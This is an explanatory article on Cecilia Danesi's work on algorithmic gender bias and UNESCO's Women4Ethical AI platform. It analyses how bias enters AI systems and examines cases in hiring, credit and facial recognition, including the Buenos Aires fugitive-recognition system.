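# Cecilia Danesi on algorithmic discrimination and gender bias in AI systems

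## Danesi's work and role in UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI

Cecilia Celeste Danesi is an Argentine lawyer who works on the law and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), especially algorithmic bias, in which an automated system's outputs systematically favour one group of people over another. She argues that AI systems reproduce and amplify discrimination, above all against women, and that diverse development teams, testing, audits and human control can reduce it. She co-directs a master's programme in the ethical governance of AI at the Pontifical University of Salamanca in Spain and belongs to Women4Ethical AI, a platform of women experts that UNESCO launched in 2023.

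Danesi came to the subject from the law of damages, which determines who must pay when someone suffers harm. UPSA's *Derechos Digitales y Auditorías Algorítmicas* (2026), the guide to a course she teaches in Salamanca, gives the fullest account of her career. After a law degree at the University of Buenos Aires, she took a master's in damages at the University of Girona, with a thesis on harm caused by self-driving vehicles. She then earned a doctorate on consumer law and AI at the universities of Perugia and Salamanca. She has also written a book on traffic accidents and won the Castán Tobeñas prize for private law from an academy in Aragon.

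In Buenos Aires she taught civil obligations and damages, and a newer subject, AI and law. Globant's *Cecilia Celeste Danesi*, a profile the software company wrote for its women's awards, credits her with opening the law faculty's first course on AI and law. The profile is promotional, so "first" deserves some caution. The course certainly existed, because a 2020 volume includes summaries of its students' papers, with one on facial recognition, one on whether using AI in hiring is compatible with the Argentine constitution, and one on liability for accidents with assisted driving.

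The Salamanca master's runs online from September to June, with a week of classes in the city. The prospectus, UPSA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), names Jesús Manuel Conderana Cerrillo, vice-dean of the human and social sciences faculty, as the other director. It lists algorithm auditor among the jobs graduates might take. Danesi's course covers algorithmic bias and human rights, the agencies that supervise AI, and the method of impact assessments and audits. The reading list includes two of her books.

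### The main texts

The earliest relevant text is "Inteligencia artificial y derecho" ("Artificial intelligence and law"), the opening chapter of the same 2020 volume. It has thirteen parts and runs to about 45 pages. The third part covers bias, human rights and "an approach towards gender equality" in about four pages. The others deal with the use of personal data, liability for damage, consumers, health, public administration, the courts, social networks, deepfakes and copyright. In 2020, Danesi treated gender bias as one of a dozen legal problems and gave more space to older legal questions about harm and consumers.

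Also in 2020 she gave a talk at TEDx Comodoro Rivadavia, in Patagonia. Globant gives its subject as algorithmic bias.

Danesi published *El imperio de los algoritmos* ("The empire of algorithms") with Galerna in 2022. The subtitle describes an AI that is inclusive, ethical and at the service of humanity. Sáenz Leandro (2024) reviewed the book in *Datificación, gobernanza y poder algorítmico*, for a Barcelona journal of international affairs, and described it as an accessible introduction for readers without technical training. According to the review, the book starts with basic concepts, then covers AI's energy consumption, bias, social networks and elections, and surveillance. The chapter on bias groups the sources of bias using what Danesi calls the P.E.A. formula, after the Spanish words for programmer, training and learning. The last chapter discusses remedies, including greater diversity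 in design, and an appendix surveys AI regulation in Spain, Portugal and Latin America.

Sáenz Leandro reports that the second chapter separates "visible" AI, such as autonomous weapons, from "invisible" AI, such as the automated decision systems inside online platforms. The review gives only these two examples, but the distinction seems to be whether the people a system affects can notice it. A weapon that picks its own target is hard to miss, while a platform that chooses and orders the offers a user sees shows only the result, which the user can rarely compare with what others see. If this reading is right, the distinction matters a good deal for discrimination, because a woman who does not know that a program has ranked her can hardly object to the ranking.

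The review is warm and presents Danesi as far from pessimistic. She supports continued innovation but insists that some decisions should not be automated, especially where fundamental rights are at stake. The review also identifies two subjects that the book leaves to others: how people in Latin America resist these systems or adapt them to their own purposes, and the role of governments. Sáenz Leandro points out that a state in a hurry to modernise can extend the power of technology companies at the expense of its citizens' rights. This complicates the hope that laws and public supervision will restrain biased systems, because the state may also be a customer of the companies it supervises.

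### Algorithms, bias and discrimination

The book begins by defining the terms needed to understand its argument about bias. An algorithm is a finite list of steps that turns an input into an output. For example, a company could write one by hand that gives employees one point for each year of service and two for each good review, then shortlists those with at least ten points for promotion. Anyone who can read these rules can see why a colleague was shortlisted.

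In machine learning, a program learns a scoring rule from data instead of having a person set the points. A company gives the program training data, such as the records of several thousand past employees, including who was promoted. The program starts with a poor rule and adjusts the weight of each piece of information until its predictions fit the records about as well as they can. The finished rule then scores people outside those records. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses many layers of weights. Its rules can contain millions of numbers, and even the engineers who built the system may struggle to explain why it ranked one person above another.

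Enzo Ferrante, an Argentine like Danesi and a computer scientist who develops machine-learning methods for medical images, defines algorithmic bias in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos*. He uses the term for systems whose predictions systematically benefit one group of individuals over another, with unfair or unequal results. One of his examples is programs that translate from English into Spanish. The English word "nurse" has no gender, while Spanish requires a choice between *enfermero* and *enfermera*. A program that has learned from existing texts tends to choose whichever form it met more often in similar sentences, and so it repeats the stereotype. A program that picked the wrong gender at random would translate badly but would not be biased, because its errors would not be systematic.

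Bias in this sense is a fact about outputs, while discrimination is a judgement that a protected group, such as women, gets worse treatment or worse results without a justification. Bias can exist without discrimination. For example, a program that selects patients for breast-cancer screening will invite far more women than men, for a good medical reason. So when a measurement shows a gap between groups, somebody still has to ask what explains it before calling it discrimination.

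Lawyers also distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, as the promotion program would if it deducted two points for being a woman. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. For example, the program might deduct two points for part-time work when most of the company's part-time staff are women. Under European Union law, the company could still defend that rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

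In *Discriminación algorítmica e ilusoria neutralidad*, López de Zubiría Díaz examines technology in the fight against violence against women, and warns that tools that are neutral in theory but discriminatory in practice would feed the inequality behind that violence. Machine learning makes such discrimination harder to prove. A court can read the line about part-time work in a handwritten rule, but a learned rule may have no such line. The person who complains then has to argue from results, which usually requires figures that only the company has.

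### The platform and its powers

Women4Ethical AI grew out of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted in Paris in November 2021. The Recommendation covers eleven policy areas, including data and health, and the sixth is gender. Under the gender chapter, governments should, among other things, set aside public money for gender equality in digital policy and keep stereotypes and discriminatory biases out of AI systems.

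UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a press release of 28 April 2023, announced that the organisation had launched the Women4Ethical AI platform that week to support governments' and companies' efforts to have women represented equally in AI. AIwire's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform* (2023) reported the reasons: too few women work in the research and design of these technologies, and designers overlook women's needs and experiences. A later account, GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference*, places the platform's start at the 63rd session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women in March 2019. The press release is the better authority, because the 2019 date can hardly be right for a platform meant to help carry out a 2021 text.

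The stated aims have since become slightly more specific. The International Association of Universities' entry *UNESCO Women4EthicalAI Network*, updated in June 2026, lists four: to promote AI governance that takes gender into account, to support policy and funding that do the same, to advance women's participation and leadership in AI, and to share knowledge and good practice.

All of this work relies on persuasion, since the platform cannot inspect a company's system, order a government to change a law, or fine anyone. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the platform's outputs as networks, events and research. The Recommendation is not a treaty, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty, so it gives the platform no enforcement power either. UNESCO (2024) calls the gender chapter "a concrete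 commitment by 194 Member States", but the commitment is political. The platform's role is to track progress on it and to study how AI affects gender equality.

Gabriela Ramos and Alessandra Sala co-chaired the platform at the time of its October 2024 conference, according to GCED Clearinghouse. Ramos was then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes Sala as global president of the association Women in AI and a senior director of AI at the image company Shutterstock. By the summer of 2026, Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO was co-chair, according to UPSA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the programme of the master's summer school, which lists Ramos as a senior fellow at an institute in Washington.

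### What the platform has produced, and Danesi's part in it

The first sizeable event was a high-level UNESCO symposium held under the platform's name in 2023. A+ Alliance's *Women 4 Ethical AI* (2023) announced that the Latin American hub of a feminist AI research network would take part. On 30 October 2024, the platform held a one-day conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris and presented its main product so far, the 58-page *Outlook Study on Artificial Intelligence and Gender*.

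The study found that women are heavily under-represented in AI work and that data broken down by gender are scarce. GCED Clearinghouse reports that it also found most countries had not addressed gender equality in their AI policies, and those that had often did so superficially. IEAI's *UNESCO Women4Ethical AI Conference*, from an institute for AI ethics in Munich, adds that the study drew on cases from health care, the workplace, generative AI, surveillance and gender-based violence, and ended with nine recommendations. The study pointed to two existing UNESCO methods as starting points, one for assessing the ethical impact of AI and one for assessing how ready a country is to deal with it. The study therefore gives the most information about who builds AI and what governments have written down. It offers only examples of how particular systems treat women, which can show that a harm occurs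 but not how common it is.

Since then the platform has added regional chapters. Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UNESCO Hosts Panel on Women in AI at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the platform's South Asia chapter organised a discussion at the 2026 summit with UNESCO, UN Women, LinkedIn and others. The panel presented early findings from a second outlook study, on South Asia, that UNESCO had not yet published.

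Danesi is a member of Women4Ethical AI, as EuroLatin Studies' *Cecilia Celeste Danesi* states. UPSA's prospectus more specifically calls her a member of the platform's "MSCG", but does not explain the abbreviation. The first two letters may well stand for "multi-stakeholder", a word that UN descriptions of the platform use, but this is a guess and does not show what her duties are.

The clearest record of Danesi's own activity is UNESCO's programme for the 2024 conference, which lists her on a 45-minute afternoon panel called "AI credentials" with Sala and three others. Feinholz moderated. Caitlin Corrigan and Eleonora Lamm presented the Outlook Study that morning. Corrigan prepared the study with a team from the platform, but it is unclear whether Danesi was on that team, so the findings should not be attributed to her.

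People from the platform also took part in the summer school at Salamanca in June and July 2026, which the university organised rather than UNESCO. Feinholz spoke at the opening session, Ramos gave a lecture on governing AI, and Danesi moderated most of the week and taught a workshop on managing projects with AI.

Outside the platform, UPSA lists Danesi as a consultant on digital transformation to the European Commission and to ParlAmericas, an association of the parliaments of the Americas. It also lists her as a member of the expert group on parliaments and digital policy at the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, and mentions an affiliation with the UN Development Programme. EuroLatin Studies confirms both consultancies. Neither profile gives dates or tasks for any of the four roles, and UPSA does not state the subject of the Development Programme affiliation.

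## How bias enters a system: programmer, training and learning

In the fourth chapter of *El imperio de los algoritmos*, Danesi divides the sources of algorithmic bias into programmer, training and learning. The source for this P.E.A. formula is a review by Sáenz Leandro, who calls it intuitive and one of the book's strengths but does not explain the three letters, so what each one covers is a matter of interpretation.

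"Programmer" presumably means the people who build the system and the choices they make. "Training" and "learning" are harder to tell apart, because in machine learning they usually describe one process, in which engineers train a program and the program learns. Danesi probably separates them by time, with training covering the examples a system receives before release and learning covering what it picks up afterwards from use. She could also have meant "training" as the examples and "learning" as the rule the program derives from them. The division by time seems the better reading because it gives each term its own stage, which suits a classification for beginners.

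### The builders' choices

*Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2021), a legal study for the European Commission, describes a planning stage in which a company or public body sets an objective, picks a type of algorithm and a set of data, and decides whether to build or buy the system. In the development stage, technical staff turn the objective into a target variable, the specific thing the program must predict.

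A lot can go wrong in that translation. For example, a company that wants a program to find good salespeople could define "good" as high sales in the first year, a high rating from a manager, or staying for five years. If many women have left the company after having children because it offers no part-time work, the five-year target will lower women's scores, even if nobody on the team is prejudiced. According to an article in Telos, the magazine of Telefónica's foundation, whoever defines success holds all the power.

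Gerards and Xenidis cite an experiment with job advertisements in which the target probably had this kind of effect. The researchers placed several adverts on Facebook and selected an identical audience for each, and the platform's software determined who in that audience saw which advert. In the most extreme results, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, and adverts for lumberjacks reached one that was 90% men. Software of this kind favours the people predicted to respond, so it can produce a gender split when predicted responses differ by gender.

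Builders also choose how to test a system, and Ferrante warns that their prejudices can influence the criteria. Suppose a program is correct for 95% of 900 men and 60% of 100 women. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which looks acceptable if nobody calculates the figures for men and women separately. Faults like these are the easiest to catch, since a reviewer can read the definition of the target before training and ask for test results by gender. Ferrante thinks a team without varied points of view will probably miss them, though whether diverse teams build less biased systems is an empirical question.

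### The examples in the training data

Ortiz de Zarate (2023) writes in *Sesgos de género en la inteligencia artificial* that the most common gender problem in data is the over-representation of men in the databases from which programs learn. Ferrante shows why this matters with the example of a program that learns to tell dogs from cats. If every dog in its training photographs is black and every cat is white, colour predicts the answer perfectly, so the program will probably label a white dog as a cat.

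Real collections of data have similar gaps. More than 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a very large collection used by researchers worldwide, come from the United States. Ferrante reports that programs trained on it labelled a Western bride in white with words such as "bride" and "wedding", but a bride in Indian dress as "performance art" or "costume". Luciana Benotti, a computer scientist in Córdoba, told the Argentine newspaper La Voz that language models learn Spanish mainly from data from Spain, although most Spanish speakers live elsewhere.

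A complete data set can still bias a system if it records unfair decisions. Gerards and Xenidis give the example of performance reviews. Managers have historically rated women lower than men for the same work, and a program may use the resulting correlation between gender and ratings as though gender affected the quality of the work. Adding more reviews by the same managers would only repeat the pattern.

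The two faults need different checks. If women are missing from the data, the program makes more mistakes about them, which an accuracy test by gender will show. If the records are unfair, the program may predict them very accurately and pass the same test, so someone also has to examine how the ratings were made. Benotti says companies could remove biases from training data by hand, much as they filter out pornography, but the work is expensive and large companies don't make it a priority.

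### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

A program that learns from unfair records can make decisions that are even more unfair. Suppose a company considered 500 qualified applicants and hired 320 of the 400 men (80%) and 40 of the 100 women (40%). A program that only reproduced this bias would also accept 80% of men and 40% of women.

Most hiring programs, however, must turn a probability into a yes or no. Suppose this one uses only each applicant's gender and accepts anyone whose predicted chance of being hired exceeds 50%. Every man has a predicted chance of 80% and every woman 40%, so the program accepts all the men and none of the women. The cut-off amplifies the bias by turning a gap of 40 percentage points into one of 100, which is wider than the gap in the company's own past hiring.

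The harsher rule is also more accurate. Predicting "hired" for every man and "rejected" for every woman matches 380 of the 500 past decisions, or 76%. A program that accepted people at random, at the old rates of 80% and 40%, would match only about 65% on average. Engineers looking for the most accurate program will therefore tend to pick the one that amplifies the bias. Choosing the likelier form also reduces a program's errors in Ferrante's translation example. If 70% of the nurses in its texts were women, always choosing *enfermera* would raise their share to 100% in its translations.

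Removing gender from the data may not stop the program from excluding women, because other details in a CV can indicate gender. If the CVs contained nothing else that differed between men and women, everybody would have a predicted chance of 72% (360 of 500), and the program would accept them all. But suppose that half the women's CVs name a women's college, and that the company had hired these 50 women at the same 40% rate as the other women. The program would then predict a 40% chance for applicants from the college and reject them. It would accept everyone else, whose predicted chance would be 76% (340 of 450). Half the women would still be excluded, even though nothing in the data is labelled as gender.

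| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.5 |
| Program that uses gender | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0 |
| Program without gender | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 0.5 |

The selection-rate ratio is the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's. In the last row, this ratio is the same as in the company's own decisions, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points. Since only the gap shows amplification, anyone who reports amplification should say which measure they used.

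The college here is a proxy, a feature that still carries information about gender after gender has been removed from the data. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known real case. Castagnedi Ramirez (2024), in *La construcción de un algoritmo «ético»*, illustrates the same problem with race, imagining a bank whose program ignores race but still rejects equally qualified Black applicants. Real CVs rarely contain a clue as clear as a women's college, but a program can combine many weaker ones, such as career breaks and hobbies. A company can detect this by comparing acceptance rates for men and women, but not if it has deleted gender from every file.

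### Measurements of amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured bias amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), using photographs labelled with the activity and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in about 67% of the training photographs of cooking. When the trained program labelled new photographs of cooking, it identified the cook as a woman in 84% of them. The gap between women and men doubled, from about 33 percentage points to 68.

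The researchers then added a constraint that kept the share of women across the whole set of predictions close to the share in the training data. This removed about 40% of the amplification on this task with almost no loss of accuracy. But the constraint was designed only to restore the original proportions, so even if it worked perfectly, the predictions would still show two women cooking for every man.

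Later work on image generators shows that such a measurement can easily mislead. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion with the pictures it was trained on. The considerable amplification of occupational gender gaps they first measured shrank drastically once they allowed for a difference in wording. Captions in the training data often state a person's gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. The generated pictures were still imbalanced, but most of the imbalance could have come straight from the training data.

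Glickman and Sharot (2025) controlled the comparison better in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, because they produced the training data themselves. They asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and people chose sad 53% of the time. A program trained on those answers chose it 65% of the time. The bias was unrelated to gender, but the result confirms that a program can turn a slight bias in human judgements into a marked one.

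The evidence on gender in current systems is thinner. In *Why does AI seem to have a problem with women?*, Badaloni and Rodà (2025) argue from recent cases that AI systems still discriminate against women, years after the problem became widely known in 2018. Their cases are good evidence that the discrimination persists. Danesi says that AI systems "reproduce and amplify" discrimination, but reproduction is much better supported than amplification. Showing amplification requires comparing a system's output with its training data, which the companies behind the largest commercial models seldom publish.

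### What the system learns in use

The standard example of learning after release is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Cordero recounts that within hours it had acquired a racist and homophobic "personality", and Microsoft had to withdraw it. The company mainly blamed hostile users. Tay had learned from strangers' abusive messages and produced similar abuse, which its programmers had not intended.

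Tay is a vivid example of a system learning bias from its users, but it is a poor model for a hiring program. A system learns from its users only if its operator has set it up to do so, and many systems keep the same rule until they are retrained. The more common danger is that the records used for retraining include the program's own decisions.

In the hiring example, suppose the company follows the program that uses gender, and another 400 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply the next year. It hires all the men and none of the women, adds the results to its records, and trains the program again. In the updated records, the hiring rate is 90% for men (720 of 800) and 20% for women (40 of 200). The gap has grown from 40 percentage points to 70, although nobody at the company has changed their mind about women. The company never finds out how well the rejected women would have done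 the job, so it can't use its records to correct the mistake.

An operator could catch this by comparing acceptance rates from one round to the next and marking which past decisions came from the program so that engineers don't treat them as fresh evidence. Gerards and Xenidis note that programs trained on labelled examples go out of date and need frequent revalidation anyway. Programs that adapt by themselves avoid this problem, but users and even experts have little control over how they change.

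### What the formula leaves out

Other authors classify the sources of bias differently. Lousada Arochena (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos discriminatorios*, separates biases in the data, the algorithm, the program's interface and the people around it. A comic on algorithmic bias from the project Data Responsibly lists data, design, objectives and use. By comparison, the P.E.A. formula has no separate category for the choice of target, for proxies, or for how people use a program's output.

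"Programmer" can include the choice of target if the word means everyone who specifies the system. But it suggests a person writing code, while the objective often comes from a sales director or a ministry. If an employer buys a finished product, the programmers work for another company and may never have heard of the job in question. A reader who takes the label literally will look for prejudiced engineers and may overlook a badly chosen target.

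Proxies fit better under "training" than under "programmer", because the link between college and hiring was in the examples and nobody decided that a women's college should count against an applicant. However, the label "training" doesn't make clear that deleting gender from the data may fail to remove the bias.

The division into programmer, training and learning leaves out how people use the output. Data Responsibly gives the example of a hiring manager whose own judgement shifts because a tool keeps suggesting the same kind of candidate. Gerards and Xenidis mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Glickman and Sharot observed a similar effect in people who worked with a biased program. They became more biased themselves, often without realising how much the program had influenced them. In all these cases the person learns, and the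 program may not have changed at all. Stretching "programmer" to include the recruiter would make the term cover anybody involved, so it would no longer help anyone find the fault.

A fourth category, for bias that arises from how people use a system, would fix this. It would also help with liability, the field Danesi worked in before AI, because an employer who blindly follows a program's ranking is at fault in a different way from the company that sold the program. The category also matters for her remedies, because she wants human control over automated decisions, and a recruiter who usually accepts the program's suggestion has very little control.

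## The cases: hiring, credit and facial recognition

In *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la ‘algocracia’*, an article about the power that algorithms now hold over public life, Danesi (2025) gives hiring programs as her first example of bias. She writes that they penalise women because the historical data favour male candidates. Her second example is facial recognition systems, which she says have much higher error rates for Black people. She gives each example a single clause, without a company, figure or source, and doesn't mention lending, so the evidence on all three cases has to come from other writers.

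### Hiring

Danesi's description closely fits Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, although she doesn't name the company. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters revealed the tool in October 2018, relying on five people who knew the project. A team at Amazon had worked since 2014 on programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Discriminación 4.0* (Commatteo and Moreyra, 2022) explains that the tool learned from ten years of applications to the company, most of them from men. It also says that Amazon adopted the tool in October 2018, but that is when Reuters reported its end. According to Data Responsibly, the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's".

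A shortage of women in the data doesn't explain this on its own. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each. The word "women's" would not have predicted who got a job, so a program trained to predict hiring would not have learned to penalize it. Either Amazon had accepted women at a lower rate, or the engineers had built the tool to reward CVs that resembled earlier ones, which would penalize any word that few men use. Amazon never published the tool, its data or its exact target, so outsiders can't tell which.

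The size of the penalty is also unknown. The engineers neutralised those terms but couldn't be sure that the program wouldn't penalise others. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is good evidence that a program can learn from a company's ordinary records to penalise women, but nobody has shown that a particular woman missed out on a job because of it.

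Commatteo and Moreyra give an older example, in which an English medical school used a program to select students. The school had more applications than it could assess in 1980, and it built the program from its past admissions files. The program discriminated against women and immigrants, much as the staff had before.

Bias can also arise before anyone reads a CV. The Inter-American Development Bank (BID) mentions a finding that Google showed adverts for better-paid executive jobs more often to men. Badaloni and Rodà describe a field test on Facebook in which an advert for careers in science and technology reached more men than women. The software was designed to keep costs down, and women are more expensive to reach because other advertisers compete for them as consumers. Danesi's explanation about historical data doesn't cover this case, because it doesn't involve past hiring decisions.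 The bias is also hard to detect from an employer's files, since a woman who never saw the advert doesn't appear there as a rejected applicant.

Employers can now give CVs to a general language model, which has learned from a huge range of text instead of one company's records. Researchers test such models by changing only the name on a CV, so any consistent difference in the score must come from the name. These tests often find bias in the opposite direction.

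In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues published an experiment in which five language models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names and backgrounds. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores than otherwise similar white men. The differences were small, equivalent to about one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired, but could affect many applicants when a model screens thousands of people.

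David Rozado used a different design the same year to test 22 models across 70 occupations. Each model received a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and had to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names, so neither sex had the better CVs overall. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, so the men's selection-rate ratio was about 0.76 (43.1 divided by 56.9). Forcing a choice between two nearly equal candidates probably exaggerates a slight preference. The models also tended to pick whichever CV came first, which suggests that some choices had little to do with merit or gender.

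Other experiments still found women at a disadvantage. A 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. CVs with men's names ranked higher in about half of the tests and those with women's names in about one in nine, with no significant difference in the rest. For a 2025 study, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of CVs for men and women in the same occupations. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and when it rated CVs, it gave the highest ratings to those of older men.

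These results can all be true because the tasks differ. A model that matches texts may never have received the training that teaches chatbots to avoid sexist answers, and some researchers suspect that this training overcorrects, though nobody has firmly established that it does. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Danesi's explanation holds for a program that learns from a male-dominated company's past decisions, but it is too strong as a general rule about hiring software, because the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. An employer can't know that direction without testing.

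### Credit

Danesi's position on lending is harder to establish. Sáenz Leandro mentions "social credit" among the subjects of the sixth chapter of Danesi's book, but that chapter is about surveillance, and the term refers to schemes that score citizens' behaviour. This section still includes lending because people often cite it as proof of the kind of bias Danesi describes.

In November 2019 a husband and wife compared the spending limits on their Apple Cards, and his was twenty times hers. Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, retell the story in an article that SSIR en Español translated. Customer service staff couldn't explain why the algorithm rated the wife so much less creditworthy. Smith herself received about half her husband's limit on another card that year, although they had the same income, expenses and debt and her credit score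 was slightly better.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card and the bank behind it, Goldman Sachs. Its March 2021 report covered nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit histories generally received similar terms. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

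Both the complaint and the finding can be accurate. A couple might share all their money but have the mortgage and older credit cards in the husband's name. A lender's program would then have records of twenty years of repayments for him and two for her, and might give him a much higher limit. The wife would see equal finances, unequal limits and no explanation, just as she would if the program had deducted points for being a woman. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing many women and men with similar histories, as the department did.

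A lender can pass that test even if women do worse overall. Smith and Rustagi point out that lenders once openly used gender and marital status to judge applicants. By the time they switched to criteria that looked more neutral, women had shorter formal credit histories, which still lower their scores. The department compared people with similar histories, so its method would not count this older disadvantage as discrimination. Danesi probably would, given how much weight she puts on biased historical data. A lender would answer that a long repayment record helps predict who will repay. Both arguments can be made under European law on indirect discrimination, which tests whether a rule is appropriate and necessary.

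Hiding an applicant's gender can make discrimination worse. In 2022, Stephanie Kelley and colleagues trained scoring programs under different legal rules, using data from an international online lender. They found that banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profits. This can happen when women repay more reliably than men. Suppose, for example, that 6% of women and 10% of men with otherwise identical files fail to repay. A program that can't use gender estimates about 8% for everybody, which makes women look riskier than they are and men safer. The researchers also found that machine learning discriminated less than older statistical methods. Their data came from one lender, and a ban would have the opposite effect in a market where women repaid less reliably.

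There is less evidence for Latin America. *PNUD advierte que la IA con sesgos reales*, a report in the business magazine Ekos on work for the UN Development Programme, relays a warning that hiring and credit algorithms tend to reflect the historical biases of their markets. The mechanism is plausible, but the warning is no substitute for data on approval rates, loan sizes and repayment broken down by sex.

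### Facial recognition

Danesi's claim about facial recognition concerns race, while the best-known study of the subject, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), measured both skin tone and sex. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people in photographs as men or women. Older test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned men, so they built one that was far more balanced by sex and skin tone. This set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

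All three programs made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on darker faces than on lighter ones. Badaloni and Rodà report that the gap in error rates was 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points by sex and 11.8 to 19.2 by skin tone, depending on the program. Darker-skinned women were affected by both gaps. Smith and Rustagi note that, in the worst case, a program misclassified about 35% of them, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

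These figures show how often the programs guessed a person's sex wrongly, which is a different task from identifying them, though they are often quoted as error rates for facial recognition. A police system compares a face with stored photographs and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. It can miss someone whose photograph is stored (a false negative) or match an innocent person to somebody else's photograph (a false positive). *Gender Shades* measured neither kind of error, and the programs it tested are now more than eight years old.

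In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on 189 facial recognition algorithms and found more false positives for women than for men, consistently across algorithms and sets of photographs. The differences by race and region of origin were larger. When algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Danesi's claim about Black people has good support, at least for that generation of software. But the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences, and developers have greatly improved their products since.

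Even a low false-match rate matters when cameras scan a crowd. Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 women pass through a station each day, and the system wrongly matches one man in 10,000 and two women in 10,000. It would flag 10 innocent men and 20 innocent women daily.

### The fugitive-recognition system in Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires connected street cameras to a list of fugitives in 2019. Balmaceda, Schleider and Pedace (2021) argue in *Bajo observación* that authorities have preferred faces to other biometric features mainly because cameras can capture them without consent, not because the technology worked best. A fingerprint scan requires a person's cooperation, but commuters may not know that their faces have been checked against the list, which makes the system similar to what Danesi calls "invisible" AI.

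AI Incident Database's *Incidente 829* reports that at least 140 people were wrongly flagged. The best-known is Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police arrested at the Retiro railway station, as Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023) recounts. They held him for almost a week because, according to Derechos Digitales' *Reconocimiento facial* (2026), he had the same name as a fugitive. Facial recognition doesn't compare names, so the software probably matched Ibarrola correctly to an official record that should never have contained his details, which means even a perfectly accurate algorithm could have led to his arrest.

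A similar fault led to the first suspension. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* reports that Judge Roberto Gallardo halted the system in April 2022 after police detained a woman who should not have been on the list. He called the city's conduct "illegitimate and arbitrary".

The Argentine computer-law observatory ODIA had meanwhile brought a constitutional action against the city. In *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), a judge ruled on 7 September that the city had unconstitutionally put the system into operation without the controls the law required. An appeal court upheld the decision on 28 April 2023. The human rights organisation CELS, which took part in the case, told Canal Abierto in *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) that the city had illegally used the system to look for more than 15,000 people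 who were not on the fugitives list.

The litigation produced strong evidence of bad records and missing oversight, but hardly any of bias. None of the published counts of wrongful stops separates women from men. Testing the software independently would also be difficult because, as Costa points out in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, the courts largely didn't examine how the city bought the program or the professional secrecy around it.

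Sáenz Leandro reports that Danesi's book criticises facial recognition in Latin America for its lack of transparency and regulation and for the power of large technology companies. Danesi taught law in Buenos Aires, but neither he nor her 2025 article mentions the city's system, so these sources don't show what she thinks of it.

The rulings have not stopped similar projects elsewhere in the country; Derechos Digitales lists ones in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. Amnistía Internacional's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) places the Buenos Aires system in a longer history of surveillance in Argentina and examines the national government's purchases of such technology.

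### Where the figure of 44% comes from

In June 2026, UN Women circulated figures on gender bias in AI systems. Radiocable's *La inteligencia artificial deja a las mujeres expuestas a más estereotipos* (2026) reports that an analysis of 133 systems detected gender bias in 44% of them, and combined gender and racial bias in 26%. These percentages may not hold for AI systems in general.

The 44% figure comes from Smith and Rustagi's article, first published in 2021. Their centre at Berkeley collected publicly known cases of bias in machine-learning systems from 1988 onwards. Of the roughly 133 systems in the collection, 59 (44%) showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. Because the collection included only systems already found to be biased, the figure doesn't measure how common bias is among AI systems in general.

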